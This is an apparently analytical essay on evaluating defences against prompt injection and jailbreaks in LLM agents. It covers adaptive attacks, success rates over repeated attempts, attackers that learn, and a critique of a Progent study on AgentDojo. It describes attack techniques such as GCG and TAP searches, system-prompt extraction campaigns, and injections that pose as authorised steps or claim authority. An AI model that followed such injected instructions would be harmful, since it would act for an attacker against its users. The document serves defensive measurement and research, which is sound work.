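Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence can't be considered robust if it fails against even one adaptive attack of the kind they describe. This is right if "robust" means that no attacker within the threat model can get through, since a single success disproves that. But a defence that fails this test may still make attacks rarer or harder to carry out.

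In the human competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking switched on, and 0.4% succeeded when the MELON defence was added. Participants still broke the defence, but they needed nearly 30 times as many submissions per success. On GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, the rates were 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it, so MELON seems not to have helped there. These figures come from one pair of tasks and an uncontrolled mix of participants, but calling MELON "broken" on both models would hide a difference that matters to anyone running them.

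To count as a counterexample, an attack must also stay within the threat model and achieve the attacker's goal, not just a high score. Ideally, it should work more than once. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. An attack that works one time in fifty still matters if the attacker can send thousands of emails, but the report should give that rate.

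Suppose the tester in the invented example adds an adaptive round. An attacker model receives a description of the defence and can send up to 200 prompts for each of the five goals. It achieves all five goals without the defence and three with it. Those three successes show that the defence does not stop all jailbreaks, although it stopped all 24 of the static attacks that had worked without it. Three out of five is a poor estimate of how often such an attacker would succeed on other goals, because the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 15% to 95%.

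### How much access and money to assume

A common objection to adaptive tests is that they assume an unrealistic attacker. Most criminals can't see a commercial model's parameters or a detector's confidence scores. They also have to pay for queries, and the company may block their accounts. A defence that fails only against a well-funded laboratory may be good enough for an ordinary product.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Following Kerckhoffs, they assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a good result reflects the strength of the defence and not the attacker's limited resources. They accept that a defence can legitimately rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption takes more computation than anyone can perform,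 whereas a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours requires only a modest amount.

Their own results suggest that an attacker often needs few queries. Where the search attack succeeded on AgentDojo, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110 across combinations of model and defence. Some of those attacks received the detector's confidence score, which a real product could hide. But participants in the email competition couldn't see the assistant's reply and still found thousands of emails that worked. The objection is stronger against the results of Zhan and colleagues, whose attacks needed the internal parameters of the agent and, in some cases, of the detector.

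Reusing an injection also lowers the attacker's cost per victim. In the Gemini study, Shi and colleagues concentrate on injections that work in many conversations because an attacker can build one cheaply and use it on many people. An injection that cost $1,000 to find and worked on 10,000 users would cost 10 cents per victim. But they say that most defences work by making attacks harder and more expensive, and that their tests leave out the rate limits, monitoring and other protections around the real product.

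Nasr and colleagues have the better argument about whether a defence deserves to be called robust. But their attack success rates poorly predict how often attackers will break into a particular product, which depends on who they are and what they can see. A tester can address both questions by starting with the most powerful attacker. If that attacker succeeds, the tester can repeat the attack without the description of the defence, then without the confidence scores, then with fewer queries. The drop in success rate at each step shows how much of the protection depends on that restriction.

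### When the adaptive attack fails

A failed adaptive attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the attack itself may have been weak. Nasr and colleagues say that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

*AutoDojo* (2026) shows that a weak attack can make a defence look more effective than it is. It ran its own adaptive attack and four earlier ones the same number of times against each target. Against a defence called DataFilter, the best earlier attack succeeded 5.7% of the time and the new one 33.4%. With no defence, the rates were 23.1% and 52.4%. A tester with only the earlier attacks would have concluded that DataFilter cut the success rate by 75% in relative terms, but the reduction was only 36% with the new attack. The undefended results would have been a warning, since even the best earlier attack failed in most of those cases.

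In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr compared two automated attacks on 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks. GCG uses gradients to optimise strings of characters placed around the attacker's instruction. TAP has one model rewrite injections based on another model's response. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%. GCG worked about as well when random choices replaced its gradient, so withstanding GCG may only show that a defence can resist a poor search.

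Neither method did well against GPT-5, which had no added defence. TAP succeeded 4.7% of the time, and GCG strings built on smaller models succeeded less than 1% of the time. Hofer and colleagues compared a small open model with a leading commercial one, which differ in size and safety training as well as age, so these results don't establish that automated attacks are losing force on newer models, though people sometimes cite such results as evidence of this. GPT-5 was also more widely vulnerable than TAP's low average suggests, because at least one of four separate TAP attempts succeeded on 30% of the task pairs.

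The attacks that worked also differed between the models. Injections that claimed authority often beat Qwen at the first attempt, but GPT-5 usually ignored them and carried on with the user's task. The injections that beat GPT-5 looked like a normal part of that task. GPT-5 also often asked the user for more details before acting, which stopped the attack. A search that starts with tricks that work on small models could easily miss those that work on larger ones.

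Hofer and colleagues also found that TAP was much weaker when a less capable model wrote the injections, so some attacks fail because of the model chosen to write them.

More recent attackers have done better against leading models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) used groups of agents that share notes as they search for injections, and found that even the most robust models it tested were vulnerable to its strongest attackers. The 65.2% success rate against GPT-5.5 in *BrowseSafe++* is consistent with this. Its results also depended on the attacker's goal. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.6% of tasks where the attacker wanted only a false or altered answer, but on 7.9% of tasks where the agent had to change something in an application.

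An adaptive test that finds no successful attack also has a much smaller sample than it seems to. If the attacker in the invented test used all 200 prompts on each of the five goals and never succeeded, the tester would have 1,000 failures. Treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. But each prompt was a revision of earlier ones, and each goal gives only one result, success or failure. With five results, the upper bound is 45%, and it applies only to attackers who search in the same way with the same budget.

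## How the rate changes with more attempts and stronger attackers

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Each of the 40 attacks in the invented test was tried only once, so the tester has to convert the result before applying it to an attacker who can make ten or a hundred attempts.

### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

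1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With the defence on, 0 of 40 attacks succeeded, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 7.2% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have a 53% chance (1 − 0.928¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. With 40 attempts, the chance would be 95%.

If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). Showing that this chance is below 5% takes 59 failed attacks for an attacker with one attempt, about 584 for an attacker with ten, and about 5,840 for an attacker with a hundred.

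Extra attempts also make a defence look less effective. Suppose a defence cuts the success rate per attempt from 60% to 6%, a relative reduction of 90%. An attacker with ten attempts at each goal would achieve nearly all the goals without the defence and 46% with it, a relative reduction of 54%. With 50 attempts, the reduction would be less than 5%. Prevention rates should therefore be reported with the number of attempts.

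### Why real curves rise more slowly

The best-known figures on repeated attempts are for Claude Opus 4.5, tested on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic charts the results in its system card, the safety report it published with the model in November 2025.

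| Attempts | Reported | Formula with p = 4.7% | Two kinds of scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The formula is far off at 100 attempts because it assumes every scenario is equally difficult. The last column instead assumes that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. This fits the three points almost perfectly, but other mixtures could too, so the fit doesn't show that 37% of the scenarios are unbreakable.

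Whatever the mixture of scenarios, attacks tend to succeed early on the easy ones, leaving the hard ones for later attempts. If scenario i has its own fixed rate pᵢ, the chance of success within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over the scenarios. This is never higher than the result of applying the formula to the average rate.

The attacker in this test was persistent but did not adapt. Gray Swan had chosen attacks from an earlier competition because they worked on several models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes the test's figures to Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, in a coding test. But the system card gives different results for the coding test. With extended thinking on, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. The formula would have predicted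 45% for 200 attempts.

### Asking the same question a hundred times

Repeating a harmful request can be enough to make a model comply, even when the request isn't disguised. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at the inference software's default temperature. In its earlier main experiment, with one response per request, all three scorers had counted no successes. With 100 responses, the scorer using the StrongREJECT criteria counted at least one success for 50% of the requests, and the researchers estimated about 42% from an informal reading. The other two scorers gave 80% and 100%, partly because they counted incoherent answers as successes.

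The two results are compatible. If each response had a 0.7% chance of being harmful, half of the requests would get at least one harmful response within 100 tries, but a test with one response to each of the 50 requests would find no harmful responses 71% of the time.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna 7B, an attack based on nested fiction succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, while a rewriting attack, in which the target model rephrases the request itself, succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses. When both attacks were limited to five responses per request, the fiction attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The limit also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may explain only part of its fall. For the fiction attack, the formula predicts 85% with five responses, again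 more than the observed rate.

### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

Two tests with almost the same success rate per attempt can differ widely in how many scenarios the attacker eventually breaks. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 makes this visible by reporting both. These results are for the model with extended thinking and no outside safeguards:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Formula's prediction |
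|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |

In the computer-use test, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. In the coding test, about 45 attempts succeeded, spread over 13 scenarios. The attempt rates alone would make the two products look equally safe. But the computer-use test had only 14 scenarios, so the 95% interval for the share of scenarios broken runs from 0.2% to 34%, and the products may differ less than the table suggests.

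The same card has a real example of a defence that looks weaker when the attacker gets more tries. Anthropic's probes inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. On the older Claude Opus 4.8, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded in the coding test by 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%, but the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts fell by only 35%, from 23 to 15.

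An attack success rate can be the share of individual attacks that work or the share of environments in which at least one attack works, so readers should check which one is reported. Anthropic's web page about prompt injection defences reports a 1.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 in a browser with new safeguards, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that worked. The share of environments in which at least one attack worked could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 100%.

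Anthropic has stopped reporting the Gray Swan benchmark behind the 63% figure because its recent models scored at or near the maximum. On the replacement, a set of 1,130 attacks, Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both benchmarks are static tests built from attacks that people had already found.

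### When the attacker learns

Learning by the attacker has the opposite effect on the curve, because it raises p from one attempt to the next. If the first 50 attempts each have a 0.1% chance of working and the next 50 each have a 2% chance, the attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Using the initial rate for all 100 attempts, the formula would give 9.5%.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, used three models as both attackers and targets: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each attacked all three, five times in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the target's earlier replies, while the target began every round afresh. Success rates on each target, averaged over the attackers, were:

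| Target | First round | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The curves were still rising at round 15. The conference's listing of the paper by Jain and colleagues has slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

These rises alone are weak evidence of learning. Each target faced 315 attackers, and 0 successes in 315 first rounds is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.95% per attempt. Over 15 independent rounds, that would give a cumulative success rate of 13%, higher than the rate observed for either Opus or GPT-5.4.

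A separate control is much more convincing. It gave attackers 15 attempts per run on three of the scenarios. Attackers that could see their previous attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while those without this memory succeeded in 0 of 36. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 tests.

With the attacker's instructions unchanged, attacks also succeeded less often when the target kept the whole conversation (17 of 54 runs) than when it started afresh for each attempt (31 of 54). A test that restarts the session after every attempt may therefore overstate the risk in a product that doesn't let the attacker restart it.

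Jain and colleagues also tried a simple defence, a paragraph telling the target to trust the main text over later additions that contradict it. Against an attacker with 15 rounds, it lowered the number of successes from 110 to 70 in 270 runs. It eliminated all 23 successes in two scenarios that relied on forged authority, but in a scenario where the attacker wanted a stored password, there were 18 successes in 45 runs both with and without it. The defence seems to work very well on one kind of attack and not at all on another, so its average effect across scenarios looks mediocre.

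Once an attacker has found an attack that works, the next target is easier to attack. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks, 67% worked again on the same model and 12% worked on other models.

### Long campaigns against prompt defences

A defence can survive hundreds of adaptive attacks and still fail later. The automated attacker built by Deep and colleagues sent ten attacks per round to a chatbot with secrets in its system prompt. A score from 0 to 1 measured how much each response leaked, and 0.9 or above counted as a critical failure. In 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, the undefended chatbot revealed everything, but no defence scored above 0.7. Deep and colleagues then let the attacker continue until it reached 0.9 or had used 500 rounds:

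| Defence | Rounds until critical failure | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on inputs | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | 490 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 | 840 |
| System prompt ranked above the user's text | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt ("sandwich") | 277 | 2,770 |

The two defences with an output filter never leaked in 500 rounds, though that filter applied nearly the same test as the scorer. A combination of all the other defences had no critical failures in 5,000 attacks. It leaked in 23 of them but never scored above 0.10, so layering limited the damage.

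The sandwich defence's leak rate rose from 0.4% in the short campaign to 3.8% in the long one. The paper defines this rate as the percentage of rounds with a leak, but it must count attacks, because one round in 25 would be 4%, while one attack in 250 is 0.4%. The long campaign's 3.8% is above the 95% interval for 1 leak in 250 (0.01% to 2.2%), which suggests that the attacker improved, though the interval treats related attacks as independent.

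Most of those leaks were minor. Any score above zero counts as a leak, including one for copying seven consecutive words from the system prompt. The campaign stopped in the first round with a critical failure, so there may have been only one critical failure in about 2,770 attacks. Even if the attacker had learned nothing and that rate had been constant, a test of 250 attacks would have had a 91% chance of finding no critical failures.

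Deep and colleagues describe a long phase of probing followed by a sudden breakthrough. Their graphs show the highest score so far, so a rare event with a constant probability would look much the same. If two defences had the same small, constant chance of failing in each round, one would still last at least seven times as long as the other in about a quarter of comparisons. The first and last rows of the table differ by that factor, and each row comes from a single campaign. The results are therefore poor evidence about which defence is strongest, though they are good evidence that all five can fail.

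The team also tested three undefended models, using each model to attack itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its peak of 0.90. Claude's slower result may mean that it was a tougher target, a weaker attacker or both.

### The same targets and a stronger attacker

Changing the attacker while keeping the targets fixed separates the two effects. A team at Google DeepMind did this in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, published in November 2026. It tested seven models in 100 scenarios, each with an injection that tried to make the model call an unrelated tool. Four Gemini models took turns as the attacker. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt:

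| Target | 3.6 Flash, 150 attempts | 3.7 Flash, 150 attempts | 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | 4 Argon, 150 attempts | 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
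| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

None of the three weaker attackers broke Gemini 4 Argon in any of the 100 scenarios. A tester who had only those attackers would have calculated an upper bound of 3% on the share of scenarios that could be broken within 150 attempts. When Argon itself was the attacker, it broke 13% of the scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320.

The 3% bound was calculated correctly, but it accounts only for chance in the draw of 100 scenarios and assumes the attacker stays the same. Running the weaker attackers on thousands more scenarios would only have tightened the bound on their own success rate, not on a stronger attacker's. Pooling the three results with no successful attacks, as 0 of 300, would have lowered the bound to 1%.

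A second table in the paper gives Argon's resistance to the 3.8 Flash attacker as 99.1% instead of 100%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the comparison.

The results at the two attempt limits can also be used to check the formula. After 150 attempts, the Argon attacker had succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66% of scenarios. From that, the formula predicts 90% after 320 attempts, which matches the observed rate, perhaps because learning and differences in difficulty cancelled out. With Argon as the target, the formula predicts a rise from 13% to 26%, but the observed rate was 34%. The gap could be a sign of learning, but with 100 scenarios it could also be chance.

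Letting the attacker learn across scenarios had a much clearer effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the Argon attacker in 35% of scenarios when the attacker started with no record of earlier successes, but in only 5% when it could save what worked and reuse it in later scenarios. Scenarios attacked this way are not independent trials, because a success in one makes the next easier.

The attacker's access also affected the success rate. The 3.8 Flash attacker broke none of the 100 scenarios when Argon's reasoning was hidden, but broke 8 when it could read that reasoning.

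The team switched off the safety classifiers and other outside defences that normally protect the Gemini models. It also chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals, such as recording someone's blood pressure, so that a model couldn't resist only by recognising a dangerous action. These figures therefore don't measure the risk of using a Gemini product. In a smaller test with the outside defences on, an attacker based on GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts. The scenarios and the attempt limit were different, so this result doesn't show how much the outside defences helped.

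The choice of attacker also mattered in the ICML benchmark. Against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3 of 105 runs and Opus itself in 15. The best attacker depended on the target. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the target, Gemini itself did slightly better than Opus. Using all three attackers produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as using only the best one, but took three times as many runs. A tester who can't tell in advance which attacker is strongest should try several.

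### Drawing the curve

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends plotting the share of goals achieved against the number of attempts. This needs no extra runs if the tester records the attempt at which each goal first fell. In the invented test's adaptive round, the attacker had 200 prompts for each of five goals and achieved all five without the defence and three with it. Suppose the first successes came at attempts 1, 2, 2, 5 and 9 without the defence, and at 12, 45 and 160 with it:

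| Attempts per goal | Achieved without defence | Achieved with defence | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100% |
| 50 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 60% |
| 200 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40% |

The same defence protects against all of the goals or fewer than half of them, depending on how many attempts the tester allows. The table also shows that the defence slows the attacker down considerably, which a single figure at 200 attempts would not reveal. Every entry is very uncertain because the sample is only five goals, however many attempts each one gets.

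For repeated responses to a fixed prompt, there is a better method than taking the responses in order. If s of n responses to a request were harmful, the estimated chance that k of them would include at least one harmful response is

1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A request with 2 harmful responses in 100 has a 19% chance of producing at least one in ten. Averaging these estimates over all the requests gives the curve without assuming that every request is equally difficult. It can't extend beyond the n responses collected.

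How many attempts the curve needs to cover depends on the product. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. A service that closes an account after five blocked prompts may need only the first part of the curve, if opening new accounts is difficult. An email assistant is more exposed because an attacker can send the same injection to thousands of people.

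The curve's label should give the attacker model and version, the date, what the attacker knew about the defence, whether it could reuse earlier successes, and which safeguards were on. A developer can then repeat the test when a stronger attacker appears and plot the new curve beside the old one. If only the attacker has changed, the gap between the curves shows how much of the earlier resistance depended on the attacker being weaker.

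## Appraising a small published study

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe published a test of Progent, a defence that enforces rules on an agent's tool calls from outside the model. They report in the abstract that Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They conclude that "the defense held".

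### How Progent works

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. The defence works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy, which lists the tool calls the agent may make and sets limits on their details, such as the recipient of a message.
2. Ordinary code checks each tool call against the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.
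3. When a tool returns a result, the language model can propose a new policy.
4. A solver compares the two policies. If the new one only removes permissions, it takes effect at once. If it adds any, somebody has to approve it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the language model proposes adding permission to read mail and post on Slack. If one of the messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the attempt fails because no rule allows the agent to send email.

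The code that checks the calls applies the policy regardless of wording, but the model that writes the policy reads untrusted text, so an attacker could get it to propose a harmful permission. Somebody would still have to approve the change. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every such change automatically, to represent a careless user. Progent also can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the user's task requires, and Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from its scope.

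### The benchmark and the design

AgentDojo simulates four applications: banking, Slack, travel booking, and a workspace with email, a calendar and files. Within each application, it pairs every user task with every attacker's goal. In the original version, 97 user tasks gave 629 cases. The injection sits where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. *AgentDojo* (2024) calls its own attacks "relatively simple". The benchmark was designed for others to add adaptive attacks, but many tests of defences use only the fixed ones.

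Narisetty and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and as the model that writes Progent's policies. In three of the applications, they paired each of the first eight user tasks with every goal, which gives 72 banking cases, 40 Slack cases and 48 workspace cases. They left out travel because the agent kept getting stuck in long loops.

Each case ran under three conditions: the standard AgentDojo attack with no defence, the same attack with Progent, and an adaptive attack with Progent. The adaptive attack was a single hand-written template that presented the attacker's action as a necessary step the user had already authorised, in order to make the policy writer allow it. The team ran the whole study three times at temperature zero.

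| Application | Cases | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 72 | 19.0% (41) | 1.9% (4) | 3.7% (8) |
| Slack | 40 | 58.3% (70) | 10.8% (13) | 4.2% (5) |
| Workspace | 48 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| Average of the three | 160 | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The figures in brackets are total successes over the three runs, worked out from the published percentages.

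### The baseline

The workspace cases can't show whether Progent works, because no attack succeeded there even without it. Narisetty and colleagues point this out, and in the example they traced, the agent saw the injection but answered only the user's question. They also found that the agent could achieve only three of the six workspace goals when asked directly, so probably no attack could have succeeded in about half of those cases. *AutoDojo* dropped the workspace application for a similar reason: in early trials, agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of the cases.

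The evidence about Progent therefore comes from 112 of the 160 cases. Leaving out the workspace raises the average attack success rate to 38.7% without Progent and 6.3% with it. The relative reduction stays at 84%, but the resistance rate falls from 95.8% to 93.7%.

### Completed tasks

Narisetty and colleagues measured how many user tasks the agent completed while under attack:

| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack |
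|---|---|---|
| Banking | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 56.3% | 28.5% |

The best evidence for Progent comes from banking, where attack success fell by 90% in relative terms and the agent completed as many tasks as before. On Slack, attack success fell by 81% and completed tasks by 56%. Some of that protection may come from the agent doing less, but probably not all of it, because attack success fell more than task completion. In the workspace, Progent halved the number of completed tasks, and there were no attacks for it to prevent.

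The study has no runs without attacks, so it can't show how Progent affects ordinary use. It also doesn't report how often the agent took no action. It does report that the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### The scorer

AgentDojo uses a program rather than a model to score attacks, but Shi and colleagues found a fault in it. For one of the Slack goals, the program checks for the attacker's tool call in the agent's log and counts the attack as successful even if Progent blocked the call. They corrected those results by hand.

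Narisetty and colleagues don't mention such a correction. The goal accounts for 8 of their 40 Slack cases, or 24 over the three runs, and only 13 Slack cases were counted as successes with Progent on. If the fault was still present, some or all of those 13 could be blocked attempts, and Progent would be better than the study suggests. The fault could also explain why the adaptive attack did worse on Slack, since an attack that leads the agent to make fewer attempts would score lower even if Progent blocked every one. Reading the logs of those 13 cases would settle whether blocked attempts were counted as successes.

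### What the three runs measure

The average of 4.2% has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, which measures how much the result changes when the same model is rerun on the same 160 cases at temperature zero. It doesn't measure how much the result would change with other attacks, user tasks or models, because none of those varied.

If the cases were independent draws from a larger population, the standard error of that average would be about 1.7 points for a single run, nearly six times as large.

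The spread for the adaptive attack is even smaller, at 0.04 points, but only by coincidence. One extra success on Slack would move a run's average by 0.8 points. The published figures are possible only if the run with the most banking successes also had the fewest on Slack, so that the two differences nearly cancelled out.

The 40 Slack cases are also related, because they combine only eight user tasks with five goals. If outcomes had a correlation of 0.3 within each task and within each goal, the 40 cases would carry as much information as about nine independent ones. A rough 95% interval for the fall in attack success on Slack would then run from 10 to 85 points. Progent very probably helped on tasks like these, but we can't tell precisely how much from this study.

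The first eight tasks on a list aren't a random sample. *AutoDojo* sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much they let outside content determine what the agent does. In four of them, from banking, Slack and travel, the choice of action is left entirely to that content. One such task is a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Attacks on undefended agents worked best on those four tasks, and Narisetty and colleagues' subsample includes only one of them.

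### One attack family and one model

Every case in the main comparison used the same attack template with a different goal inserted. The study therefore has 160 cases but only one example of a static attack.

The study also uses only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. A weak agent may follow fewer injections, and a weak policy writer may produce worse rules. Narisetty and colleagues list both as limitations. Running the same agent with a stronger policy writer would have separated the two effects, and might have shown whether the agent completed fewer tasks because of poor policies.

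### An adaptive attack that did worse

When an adaptive attack succeeds less often than the static one, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it never ran the adaptive attack on the undefended agent. If the attack had succeeded 40% of the time there, its 2.6% success rate against Progent would be good evidence for the defence, but if it had succeeded only 3% of the time, Progent would have had almost nothing to stop.

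Narisetty and colleagues write that their low number "may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense". Disguising the action as routine may have made the request less forceful, so the agent followed it less often. The abstract's statement that the defence held is harder to justify than this later passage.

The average also hides that the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one on Slack but more often on banking. The paper dismisses the rise in banking, from 1.9% to 3.7%, as within one standard deviation, although it is larger than the standard deviation of either figure. The standard attack succeeded four times and the adaptive one eight times over three runs, so the rise could easily be chance, but so could much of the fall in the average.

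A real attacker could choose the better template for each application, which would give an average of 4.8%. *AutoDojo* makes the same point about its own results, which are sometimes lower than the static attack's because its search can't return an existing attack unchanged.

The attacker had a budget of one attempt. The template was adaptive in the sense that its writers knew how Progent works, but it did not change in response to failures. The three runs repeated identical text at temperature zero, so they don't amount to three attempts by a persistent attacker.

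### Wording the claim

In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the strongest claim that the study by Narisetty and colleagues supports is close to a pure description of the test:

*With Qwen2.5-7B as both agent and policy writer, Progent cut the success of AgentDojo's standard attack from about 33% to 5% on 112 banking and Slack cases. Completed Slack tasks fell by more than half. One hand-written attack aimed at the policy writer succeeded in about 4% of the same cases.*

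Every case counts equally in these percentages, so they differ slightly from the averages by application. The claim that Progent caused the fall is reasonable because the model, tasks and attack were the same in both conditions.

To support the stronger claim that Progent greatly reduces prompt injection in AI agents generally, a study would need to test several agent models from different developers, on a random or complete set of user tasks, against attacks from several families. It would also need runs without attacks, to show that the agents remain useful.

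Another claim would be that *rules enforced outside the model are harder for an adaptive attacker to beat than defences that try to recognise attacks*. Narisetty and colleagues say their result is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't establish it. They compare their 2.6% success rate with the rates above 90% that Nasr and colleagues achieved against other defences, but acknowledge that the set-ups and attacks differed too much for a controlled comparison. Testing the claim requires the same attackers, cases and budgets for both kinds of defence. The attackers should already have succeeded against undefended agents, and some should try to reach their goals using only calls that the policy allows.

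### How much of that evidence exists

Shi and colleagues reported a larger effect than Narisetty and colleagues. With GPT-4o as agent and policy writer, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, a relative reduction of 97%, and barely changed how many tasks the agent completed. Shi and colleagues used all four applications but removed two travel goals that involved steering the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. The models, the choice of tasks or the scoring fault on Slack could explain the gap between this 97% reduction and the 84% that Narisetty and colleagues found.

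The study also compared three ways of handling policy changes. The attack success rate was 2.5% when the initial policy stayed fixed for the whole task, 1.0% when all changes were approved automatically, and 0% when a person reviewed the initial policy and every added permission.

Their adaptive tests used three attacks: an instruction addressed to the policy writer, a request to permit whatever the attack needed, and an automated search called AgentVigil. All three raised attack success only slightly, even with automatic approval. These tests are broader than the one by Narisetty and colleagues, but the defence's own developers ran them.

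*AutoDojo* provides independent evidence. It tested Progent on five models with 389 cases each, using a search that revised each injection over six rounds. The attack success rates were:

| Model | Static, no defence | Static, Progent | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 8.2% | 52.4% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 1.5% | 34.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 2.8% | 16.5% | 4.6% |
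| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.9% | 1.8% | 8.7% | 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The adaptive attack test includes an undefended control, which the smaller study lacks, and Progent reduced the attack's success rate by 72% to 90% in relative terms. This benchmark therefore supports most of the claim about agents in general. The main exception is usefulness. In runs without attacks, Progent lowered task completion on AgentDojo by at most 10.6 points, but on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks, completion fell from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini.

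The claim about adaptive attackers is partly supported. On GPT-4o mini, the same search raised attack success against the filter PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, while success against Progent hardly changed. But the attacker had no information about which defence it faced, and it was developed against a version of Progent with a different policy writer from the one in the final test, so a better-prepared attacker might succeed more often. On DeepSeek, even this attacker beat Progent in 5 of the 24 cases where the user had left the choice of action open, compared with 13 of the other 365.

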